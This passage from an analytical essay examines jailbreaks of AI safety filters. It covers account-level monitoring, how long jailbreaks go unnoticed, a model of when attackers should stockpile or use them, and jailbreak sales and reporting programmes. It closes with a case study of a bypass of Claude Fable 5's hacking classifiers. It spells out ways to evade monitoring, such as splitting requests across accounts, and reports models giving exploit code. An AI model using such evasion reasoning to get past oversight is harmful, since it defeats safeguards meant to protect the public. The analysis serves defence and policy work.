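Most of the fixes with published numbers came from paid testers, government experts or automated searches. A company could learn a good deal from such testing without releasing the filter to the public. This weakens the reply somewhat, because defenders don't depend entirely on public traffic to learn.

Ordinary traffic is more useful for showing what legitimate users ask. Testers paid to attack a filter can't say how often it will block a nurse or a chemistry student. OpenAI uses examples from real traffic to train its models' refusal behaviour on biology. For Astra, it also built hacking exercises from real conversations, and it describes these as much more realistic than its earlier invented ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve Anthropic's classifiers too.

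Public traffic also includes attacks the testers didn't think of. Their value is hard to estimate because companies rarely publish how many of their fixes began with a jailbreak found in their logs.

### Patterns across requests and accounts

A company can catch some attackers without recognising their jailbreaks. Batch-level monitoring can detect people who are still searching for a jailbreak, because most of their attempts fail and the failures form a pattern.

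Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of an honest user's requests. Honest users would then average 0.1 flags per 200 requests, and if the flags are independent, only about one in 6,500 would get three or more. An attacker whose requests are flagged 5% of the time would get about ten. The company could review every account with three flags in 200 requests and catch nearly all such attackers. But false alarms cluster around certain people, such as biologists, so the company would have to review more than one honest user in 6,500.

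OpenAI reviews accounts that pass set risk thresholds, first with software and sometimes with people. It may then monitor an account more closely, invite the user to apply for trusted access, restrict the account or ban it. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk also get a version of Astra that refuses more hacking requests. This makes practicing attacks less useful, because someone who attracts attention while testing then studies a stricter filter than most people face.

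Attackers can weaken all of this by using multiple accounts. If the attacker in the example spreads the 200 requests over 100 accounts, each account sends two and none can reach three flags. The company would have to link the accounts through payment details, network addresses or similarly worded requests. OpenAI says the threat includes people who combine harmless-looking steps across sessions, accounts and products, and its monitoring for Astra uses more context from other conversations. Bans are also less effective against someone who can switch to a stolen account.

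Privacy rules also limit which requests a company can connect. OpenAI has agreed not to keep some business customers' data, and some requests arrive with nothing linking them to an earlier conversation. OpenAI says its system for catching misbehaviour by Astra itself can't join these unlinked requests into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically. Its monitoring for misuse probably has similar trouble with them, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

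Third-party apps create another gap. A homework app built on an OpenAI model may send thousands of people's requests through one account, and banning that account would cut them all off. OpenAI lets the app's developer attach an identifier for each user so that it can act against one person. If the developer leaves the identifier out, an attacker's requests are mixed in with everyone else's.

### How long a jailbreak stays unnoticed

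How soon a company notices a jailbreak depends heavily on how often people use it. If each use has a chance $p$ of being noticed, independently of the others, the company notices after $1/p$ uses on average. With $r$ uses a day, the average time in days is

$$\frac{1}{p\,r}$$

Suppose the company has the same 1% chance, $p$, of noticing each use of any prompt, so detection takes 100 uses on average. A prompt used 10,000 times a day reaches 100 uses in about 14 minutes, while one used five times a month takes 20 months. The company therefore detects popular techniques much sooner than rarely used ones.

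The company then has to repair the filter. If that takes the 1 to 10 days Anthropic expects, people could use the popular prompt another 10,000 to 100,000 times before the filter is fixed. Nearly all of the delay for that prompt is repair time, so faster retraining would help a lot. It would make almost no difference for the quiet prompt, which goes unnoticed for nearly all the time it works.

The real gap is probably wider, because some detection depends on repetition. A popular prompt appears in many accounts with nearly the same wording, and somebody is likely to post it where the company can read it. But a quiet attacker who developed the jailbreak on the same service may have set off many alarms before it worked, as AISI's automated attack did. An attacker who practised elsewhere would avoid that risk.

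A quiet attacker may also need fewer than 100 uses. A weapons project might take 50 questions, which fits Anthropic's estimate of dozens. If each question has a 1% chance of being detected, the attacker has a 61% chance of finishing unnoticed ($0.99^{50}$). If the company could raise the detection rate to 5% per question, that chance would fall to about 8%.

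## Whether attackers use, save, sell or report a jailbreak

A jailbreak that someone uses a few times a month can go unnoticed for more than a year, and one that nobody uses never appears in a company's logs. This gives whoever has a jailbreak a reason to save it. Models keep improving, so the same jailbreak might get them far more valuable help in a year than it does today. But it might stop working before then, because the company retrains its filters or someone else finds and reports it.

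### The value of waiting

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* turns this trade-off into a small model. If a jailbreak has a half-life of $h$ months, its chance of still working after a delay of $d$ months is

$$2^{-d/h}$$

The model also assumes that AI capability doubles every $t$ months and that each doubling adds the same amount to what a working jailbreak is worth. One that would earn a criminal \$100 today would earn \$200 after one doubling and \$300 after two. Relative to its value today, then, a jailbreak that still works after $d$ months is worth $1 + d/t$. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of waiting:

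$$U(d) = 2^{-d/h}\left(1 + \frac{d}{t}\right)$$

The best delay comes from comparing what a little more waiting gains with what it costs. As a proportion of the current expected value, the net gain per month is

$$\frac{U'(d)}{U(d)} = \frac{1}{t + d} - \frac{\ln 2}{h}$$

The first term is the gain from better models. It shrinks as time passes, because each doubling adds the same fixed amount to a larger total. The second term is the loss from the jailbreak's chance of failing, and it stays the same. The attacker should wait until the two are equal, which happens at

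$$d^{*} = \frac{h}{\ln 2} - t$$

If this number is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

For $t$ the essay takes 4.3 months. This is roughly how long it takes for the length of task that AI models can complete to double, as measured by METR, a research organisation. The results depend heavily on the half-life:

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value relative to immediate use |
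|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Less than a day | Almost 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

Waiting raises the jailbreak's expected value only if its half-life is longer than about three months. With a six-month half-life, the attacker waits more than four months for an expected gain of about a fifth, so even a mild reason to hurry could change the decision. With a twelve-month half-life, waiting nearly doubles the expected value, but the jailbreak is slightly more likely than not to fail when the attacker tries it.

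No one seems to have measured the half-lives of jailbreaks kept private. Anthropic expects to fix a weakness within days of learning about it, but at least one public jailbreak reportedly still worked after about a year and a half. Some half-lives are probably shorter than three months and others longer, so we can't use the model to determine whether attackers in general should wait.

### How the assumptions change the answer

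The essay concedes that linear growth in value may be wrong in either direction. If the value of a jailbreak doubled whenever capability did, the expected value would be

$$2^{d/t - d/h}$$

which grows forever if the half-life is longer than 4.3 months and shrinks from the start if it is shorter. An attacker with a six-month half-life would never have a reason to stop waiting. If the value levels off instead, as it might for a fraudster who gains little from a model that writes even better spam, the best delay is shorter than in the table.

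For weapons, a model's usefulness to an attacker probably jumps at a capability threshold rather than rising smoothly. A model that can't get a novice to a working weapon is of almost no use to that novice, who therefore loses almost nothing by waiting for a better one. Suppose the first model capable enough is a year away and the jailbreak has a half-life of three months. The jailbreak has only about a 6% chance of still working by then, but saving it is still better for the novice than using it now. Saving is thus most attractive where the stakes are highest, although with a half-life this short it will usually fail.

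The model's assumption of steady decay is also doubtful, because filters often change in jumps. A company may release a new AI model with a new classifier, and that release is what the attacker was waiting for. If the new AI model makes a jailbreak twice as valuable, waiting is worthwhile only if the jailbreak has a more than 50% chance of still working. Most of the older jailbreaks that Anthropic's researchers tried on current classifiers almost never got through. But according to the essay, some new AI models are vulnerable to very common jailbreaks.

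The best delay also depends on how long the attacker can afford to wait. Suppose a jailbreak has a six-month half-life and the attacker has a 5% chance each month of getting arrested, running out of money or losing interest. The effective half-life falls to about 4.2 months, and the best delay falls from 4.4 months to 1.7. Many of the criminals in the Talos logs wanted money soon, and hobbyists usually want an audience. A government agency could wait much longer. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are already stockpiling jailbreaks. The author also expects later interest from skilled people who now find models too weak to be worth jailbreaking.

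An attacker can also use a jailbreak occasionally while saving it for a stronger AI model. If each use has a 1% chance of detection, as in the earlier example, five uses a month add about the same 5% monthly risk. The attacker could make some money this way, but the jailbreak would have a shorter half-life. The model leaves out this option because it treats a jailbreak as something that can be used only once.

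The most important assumption for consumer filters is that a saved jailbreak starts out secret. An attacker who developed one on a hosted chatbot has probably already triggered alerts. The attacker also has to check occasionally that the jailbreak still works, and the company might notice any of these checks. Developing it on an open-weight model avoids most of this exposure, but then the consumer filter taught the attacker little or nothing. So the attackers who learn most from a company's filters also give that company the best chance to make what they learned useless.

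### Stockpiled software flaws

Stockpiling is well documented for software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw with no public fix, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. For comparison with jailbreaks, the essay cites a median survival time of about five years from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Ablon and Bogart obtained data on 207 exploits that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016, and could estimate survival for 127 of them. They counted an exploit as surviving until someone else discovered its flaw and made it public. Many exploits were still surviving when the study ended, so they used statistical methods that account for incomplete survival times.

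The exploits lasted an estimated 6.9 years on average, and half lasted at least 5.07 years. A quarter lasted no more than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.53 years.

These figures show that steady decay is a fair approximation for software flaws. If the risk of discovery never changed, an average life of 6.9 years would imply a median of 4.8 years, with a quarter of exploits dead by 2.0 years and three quarters by 9.6. The real figures are close to this, except that somewhat more exploits died early. They do not show whether filters change as smoothly as software does.

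With a five-year half-life, the timing model implies that an attacker should hold a jailbreak for about seven years, and would gain nearly eight times the value of using it immediately. This result is absurd because a chatbot jailbreak probably won't last until 2033.

Jailbreaks probably stop working sooner than software exploits do. A software maker can publish a fix, but many customers install it late or never, so even a publicly known flaw stays useful. An AI company can change the filter on a hosted model for everyone at once. Attackers can also test software exploits in private, as they can test malware against antivirus products. And the software maker usually isn't watching when someone uses an exploit against a victim, whereas an AI company keeps records of most requests.

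That last difference affects the reason for saving an exploit or a jailbreak. None of the vulnerability researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a customer's use of an exploit had exposed it. They mostly blamed software revisions, and less often other researchers who found the same flaw. They rarely learn what customers do with an exploit, so their opinion is weak evidence. But if use seldom exposes an exploit, a government has little reason to hold it back for fear of losing it. The owner of a jailbreak for a hosted model has more reason to fear that using it will expose it.

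The RAND figures are uncertain even for software. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes the dataset as small and possibly idiosyncratic, and notes that it measures how often flaws become public. A rival agency's discovery of the same flaw would not be counted if the agency kept it secret. By this measure, others found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpiled flaws in a typical year. Another RAND study, based on public records, found that flaws lasted about three years on average in the two longest-lived categories of software it highlights.

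The study's account of the exploit trade may be more useful here than its figures for how long flaws last. Some government buyers limit how many flaws they hold for any one system, so they pay developers to keep others "on the shelf" for later. One team estimated that half of its exploits stayed on the shelf, at the risk of someone else finding the flaw before a customer wanted it. Another team said that 99% of its exploits went to customers. Ablon and Bogart suggest that an attacker needs only a few spares for each target because individual flaws last so long. If jailbreaks stop working much sooner, a serious attacker would need more spares, or a team that can replace them quickly.

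### Selling a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak but has no use for dangerous help can sell it. Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may have an incentive to sell a jailbreak on a black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it. The seller gets paid without waiting for better models, and the buyer takes on the risk that the jailbreak will stop working.

A seller can also charge customers to use a jailbreak without revealing it. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. A pentest, or penetration test, is an attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, ideally with the owner's permission. Customers of such a tool presumably don't need to know anything about safety filters.

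Exploit sellers have a similar arrangement. Ablon and Bogart describe leases that typically last about two years and that the customer can often renew. The seller keeps the rights to the exploit but can't enforce limits on how the customer uses it, so some sellers see no point in leasing.

Selling a jailbreak makes it harder to save for later because customers use it. Each new customer sends more requests to the AI company, and those requests probably share features that a classifier or batch-level monitoring could detect. Exploits that the RAND study's group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. With only nine such exploits, the difference could easily be chance, but we would expect exploits to have shorter lives if more people knew about the flaws.

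One especially bad effect of selling a jailbreak is that the buyer can do harm without having learned to make one. A hobbyist with no interest in weapons could spend months practising on a public chatbot, and a buyer could get the benefit in an afternoon. The five premises don't require the person who learns and the person who does harm to be the same.

### Reporting a jailbreak to the company

Many people who find jailbreaks want them fixed. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a researcher who wants to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's bug bounty for weapons jailbreaks must be accepted to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the report against criteria the researcher can't see. Researchers the company turns away have no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak to it directly. Testing for harmful answers also violates the companies' usage policies, so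 reporting a jailbreak may mean admitting to a breach.

Anthropic handles jailbreaks for hacking differently. After the U.S. government intervened over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company opened a programme for reporting such jailbreaks of that model and published a shared scale for their severity. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit without an NDA, publish at a time agreed with Anthropic, and tell other companies about the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same terms for weapons jailbreaks. They suspect that Anthropic limits these terms to hacking more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk.

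The other large developers have no comparable programmes. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but couldn't describe a jailbreak method, and that Google didn't promise a reply. They also dispute that fixes must take so long. The rapid-response experiment by Peng and colleagues supports their view, at least for older models and attackers who weren't adapting.

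SpaceXAI asks people to email its safety team, and in October 2025 Barton-Cooper did so to report a universal jailbreak. The report included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. The article suggests that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging such reports, since a record that they knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. That motive is plausible, but the article gives no evidence that it explains why SpaceXAI sent no further reply.

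NDAs have a purpose, because if a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the company fixes it, anyone can use it in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and object mainly to secrecy that continues after the fix. The older custom in software was an embargo of a few months, during which a researcher could still warn other affected companies in private. Anthropic has followed a 90-day disclosure deadline for flaws it finds in other people's software, and will apply new timelines from January 2027. It's hard to see why jailbreaks for its own models should stay secret indefinitely, except perhaps where describing the method would help people find the next one.

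Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre broadly welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes in *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they also warned of the work involved in sorting through reports, and said that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They left open what incentives participants need, and how companies should work together when one jailbreak affects several models.

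An attacker's decision to save a jailbreak also depends on whether others who independently find the same technique report it, because reports shorten its half-life. If many of them stay silent because the reporting terms put them off, the attacker can wait longer before using it. In the timing model, increasing the half-life from six months to twelve triples the best delay. A poor reporting system therefore makes stockpiling jailbreaks more worthwhile, as well as leaving known ones unfixed.

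### A clearing house for jailbreaks

For the short term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs, published grading criteria, year-round programmes and regular sharing of jailbreak data between companies. Companies may already share some of this data through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to check who the researchers are, grade their reports by a common standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish their work and pay them from a fund that the companies finance. It would also publish how long each company took to fix its models.

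The idea that developers should warn one another is not new, and Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* makes a similar case. Gleave has an interest in the outcome because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. But he and Barton-Cooper also have more direct experience of reporting jailbreaks than most of their readers.

The model for the clearing house is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process. A central body would suit jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because the first company to receive a report has no strong reason to protect its competitors' customers.

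CERT/CC has already coordinated at least one such case. Its notice on a jailbreak called Inception, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to April 2025, covers services from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to CERT/CC, identical wording worked on all of them. Every affected company could therefore learn about the problem from one public source, which is much of what a clearing house is for.

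Reporting a jailbreak may not get it fixed. In December 2026 a researcher who had worked with CERT/CC complained that Anthropic was not answering messages about a jailbreak called Inception. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report on the complaint, says that the researcher had found seven jailbreaks that together drew dangerous information out of various chatbots, from petrol bomb recipes to advice on enriching uranium. Two worked on Claude. Anthropic marked both as "resolved", but a few days before the company's stock market listing the researcher tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked.

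The complaint gives one side of a dispute. If it is accurate, a publicly described jailbreak survived for about a year and a half, through several generations of Claude models. If jailbreaks had a half-life of three months, the chance of one lasting that long would be less than 2%. Some jailbreaks evidently last much longer, but not necessarily the ones that matter most. A company may leave a jailbreak alone because it yields only information that is easy to find elsewhere, and the complaint doesn't establish that Inception gets past Anthropic's weapons classifiers. The complaint does show a limit of a clearing house, which can pass on a report but can't make a company act on it. Publishing repair times would put some pressure on companies, provided that someone outside the company checks the repairs.

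### Keeping quiet for other reasons

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a prominent pseudonymous jailbreaker, announced a universal jailbreak but said they were withholding it, and expressed a fear of "more model bans". The month before, the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable 5, and Anthropic had cut off all public access. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that these restrictions came after officials heard, within days of the model's release, that researchers at Amazon and elsewhere had jailbroken it.

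After that, a hobbyist with a powerful jailbreak had a reason to stay silent that the timing model doesn't include. Publishing it could lead the government to take away a model that the hobbyist and many other people like using. Nobody can check a jailbreak that its owner won't show, so Pliny's announcement is weak evidence that this one worked as described, but better evidence that some skilled people have stopped publishing everything they find. Pliny apparently wasn't waiting for a stronger model, but the company still loses the chance to fix the jailbreak.

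NDAs may have a similar effect on people who would otherwise take part in official tests. When OpenAI launched a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found largely critical reactions on the discussion site Hacker News. One user wrote that the subject matched their interests but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". If such people opt out, a company's test results reflect only the testers who accepted its terms. SC Media reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing before Fable 5's launch produced a handful of successful jailbreaks. That count excludes any jailbreaks that testers kept to themselves or that were known only to people who never took part.

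### What saving hides from defenders

If attackers do save jailbreaks, the ones that appear on consumer systems are not a fair sample of what they have. In the timing model, attackers quickly use the jailbreaks that are likely to fail soon and save those that should last. Suppose they have 100 jailbreaks, 80 with a half-life of one month and 20 with a half-life of twelve months. They use the 80 at once and keep the 20 for about 13 months. During the first year, the company sees only short-lived jailbreaks and may well conclude that its filters make what attackers learn obsolete within weeks. After the 13 months, about nine of the 20 saved jailbreaks still work, and a more capable AI model is available.

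A low rate of serious attacks on today's chatbots is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and so are the logs and public collections described earlier, which contain mostly simple tricks. But we would see the same absence of sophisticated attacks if few people were capable of them. If every month without such attacks is counted as a sign that attackers are saving jailbreaks, no evidence could disprove that theory.

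If attackers are saving jailbreaks for better models, the weeks after a major release should bring jailbreaks that would also have worked on the previous model. A company could test this by running each newly discovered jailbreak against stored copies of its older models and filters. A jailbreak that beats last year's version but never appeared in last year's logs may be new, or someone may have been saving it. A single case can't show which, but a comparison across releases might. If attackers are saving jailbreaks, more of these should appear after a release that greatly improves capability than after a minor update that attracts just as much attention from jailbreakers.

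## One model at two levels of protection: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ only in the filters Anthropic puts around it. Anthropic launched both on June 9, 2026, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5 was the most capable model the company had ever offered to the public, so an attacker with a saved jailbreak might have waited for a release like it. By June 12, the US government had learned of a way past Fable 5's filters.

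### How tiered access works

Under tiered access, a company decides how far to trust a customer before any request arrives. Ordinary customers get the model with the full set of filters. A customer who needs fewer restrictions applies, explains the work and lets the company check who they are. If the company agrees, it loosens the filters that interfere with that work, and it can tighten them again later. IANS's *Anthropic Releases ‘Fable 5’ as Guardrailed Version of Mythos* (2026) quotes the security specialist Summer Fowler, who compares this to privileged access, in which a firm gives only certain employees control over its most sensitive systems. Fowler describes such access as "tiered, monitored, justified, and revoked" when someone misuses it.

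Companies need something like this because a classifier can't identify who sent a request. Anthropic divides hacking-related requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It prohibits the first outright, which includes requests for ransomware or for ways to sabotage a power plant. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing and writing exploits, which security professionals and criminals both do every day. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and the benign category covers tasks like debugging and installing patches.

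For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says that what matters is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It blocks these requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit them to people it knows are legitimate. The attackers in Talos's logs claimed to have permission, and the models often accepted these claims. Vetting replaces such claims with a single check made outside the conversation.

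Anthropic loosens the filters by subject. Its first partners, in Project Glasswing, defend important software and infrastructure, so they got Mythos 5 without the hacking filters. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the hacking ones. A vetted biologist who wanted help with a cyberattack would still have to get past a classifier, probably the same one used for the public.

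### The fallback and the safety margin

The fallback to a weaker model (at first Claude Opus 4.8) applies to requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation. At launch, it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic says Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the rest.

The fallback mainly helps honest users, who get a decent answer from Opus instead of a refusal. It may also reduce how much people practice getting around the filters. Fable 5's filters interfere with many legitimate uses, unlike Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, but a programmer who gets a good enough answer from Opus is less likely to keep rewording the question.

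The filters interfere so much because Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin also protects against jailbreaks. Take the toy filter again, where real danger begins at a score of 0.8 and the filter blocks everything above 0.6. Suppose a jailbreak makes every request look 0.1 safer than it is. A request that deserves 0.65 now gets through, but it is harmless. A request that deserves 0.8 looks like 0.7, and the filter still blocks it. If danger begins at $d$ and the filter's threshold is $\tau$, a jailbreak that lowers scores by $s$ reaches dangerous requests only when

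$$s \geq d - \tau$$

With the threshold at 0.6, the jailbreak has to lower scores by 0.2. If the company moves the threshold down to 0.4, the jailbreak has to lower scores by 0.4, but the filter also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the margin, or at most ambiguous requests. It considers this less serious than a universal jailbreak or a narrow harmful one, which unlocks a single dangerous behaviour.

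A large margin gives more people an innocent reason to look for ways past the filter, and some of them will succeed. The tricks they find will mostly get them only into the margin, which is harmless in itself. But FAR.AI broke two other models by combining simple techniques, so a trick that lowers the score by only 0.1 could be useful to someone who has several others.

The margin also made Fable 5 harder to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not test the model fully, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the programming benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Outsiders who can't measure what a model can do will also struggle to judge how much its filters are holding back. Anthropic probably made this harder by silently changing some answers, a practice it soon dropped.

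### What testers had found before launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with good test results and one warning. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent the model single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner applied any one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could restart whenever a filter blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, though most of the tasks were very simple.

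The warning came from AISI, which made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic therefore wrote in the model's system card, the safety report it publishes with each release, that breaking the hacking safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

These results are better evidence about hobbyists than about serious attackers. Someone who copies a technique from a forum and tries it once will probably fail, judging by the outside partner's similar test. AISI's staff are persistent experts, and they were making progress within a short time.

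Anthropic prepared for the filters to fail occasionally. It began keeping all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who could previously have their data deleted immediately. This lets it monitor requests in batches to detect attacks spread across many of them. Anthropic said its goal was to make any remaining universal jailbreak slow and costly enough that it could catch the attacker before they used it at scale.

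### From launch to shutdown and back

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. After hearing of their report, the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Friday, June 12, three days after the launch. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, whether inside or outside the United States. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

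Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Many of the people who lost access were defenders. A few days into the shutdown, Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that the same tools help both attackers and defenders.

On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5's earlier return suggests that officials trusted a list of known organisations more than a classifier, although they may also have wanted the defenders back at work.

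### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic argued that the bypass had only reached the safety margin, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. It tested other models on the same material and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

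This is a strong argument about what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5, but a weaker one about what they could have got. Testers who want to prove that a bypass exists will often stop at the first convincing example, which may be an easy one. To find out what else the technique could get out of the model, someone would have to try it on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to such models, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

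The exploit code also fits the account less well than the rest. Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk dual use, and much of that falls within the safety margin. But it classes developing exploits as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. The code may have been trivial, as Anthropic's tests suggest, but it was still of a kind the filters were meant to stop.

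The government invoked national security and acted on the report within days. Officials would have struggled to establish in that time whether the technique could get anything worse out of the model, and only the filters kept the public from using its strongest hacking abilities. If the technique had turned out to be universal, waiting two weeks could have done great harm. But if officials treat every bypass as an emergency, any company that launches a capable model should expect to lose it, since Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully robust to jailbreaks.

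The outcome didn't settle who was right. Researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had trained a new classifier, so its decision doesn't show that it accepted that the original bypass was minor.

### The new classifier

The new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The lack of detail matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts. Those attempts would also trigger about 99 blocks, which the company could notice.

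The figure applies to one technique, which Anthropic could study with the help of the people who found it. Peng and colleagues' rapid-response experiment suggests that a retrained filter should also stop many variants, but less reliably. The new classifier also flagged more of Fable 5 users' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

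- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique in the first place.

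If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total gives a minimum level, which assessors can raise. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the company had no quick way to fix the problem.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in software used all over the internet. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

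If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon bypass would probably also score zero for capability gain, making it CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the scale just after arguing that the bypass didn't matter because weaker models could do the same things, and the first axis makes that argument a rule. The rule is still sensible, because a jailbreak that unlocks only what anyone can get elsewhere does little harm.

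The scale is less useful for measuring what attackers learn. It scores what a jailbreak yields on the current model, so a technique that unlocks nothing new today could get CJS-0 even if someone is saving it for a stronger model. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, and AISI's automated attack on the earlier classifiers took months. This scoring is reasonable for a company deciding which report to deal with first, but a long run of low scores wouldn't show that nobody is getting better at beating the filters.

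### What practice on Fable 5 is worth

Fable 5 is both a consumer product and a high-stakes system, so a person who finds a universal jailbreak for its hacking filters effectively has Mythos 5 and doesn't need the technique to work on another system.

Practice on Fable 5 is worth much less against Mythos 5 itself. To get into the restricted version without permission, an outsider has to deceive the people who vet applicants, steal an approved account or find an insider to help. Rewording requests to a chatbot teaches nobody how to do these things. The risk depends mostly on how many organisations have access and how well they protect it. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account. With $n$ organisations, the chance that at least one does so is

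$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

which is 18% for 20 organisations and 78% for 150. The 1% is invented, but Anthropic has extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations, so the larger number is realistic. A stolen account does less damage if the company notices quickly and shuts it off. The fraudster who jailbroke Gemini probably used stolen keys, so attackers already take this route with ordinary products.

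The Amazon report also supports the defenders' side. Within three days of the launch, outside researchers had shown that a gap remained after all the paid testing. Anthropic fixed it, and nothing in its account suggests that criminals had used the technique first. But Amazon is one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, and its researchers could presumably have tested Fable 5 without a public release. The case shows that having more skilled people test a filter helps, but it provides little evidence about the value of opening the filter to millions. We also know about this bypass only because the people who found it reported it.

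### What Anthropic has loosened since

Fable 5 began with almost all biology blocked because Anthropic no longer thought the narrow weapons filters on its older models were enough. One reason was that models had become much better at practical science. In a test based on unpublished gene therapy data, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

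Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would delay the model by weeks or months, so it chose to launch with a crude one and improve it afterwards. It then consulted experts and rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses. After the August update, Fable 5 could answer everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

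The hacking filters changed in September with a new version of the model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public could now use the new version to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the filters.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the public model's filters |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with a large margin for hacking and nearly all biology blocked |
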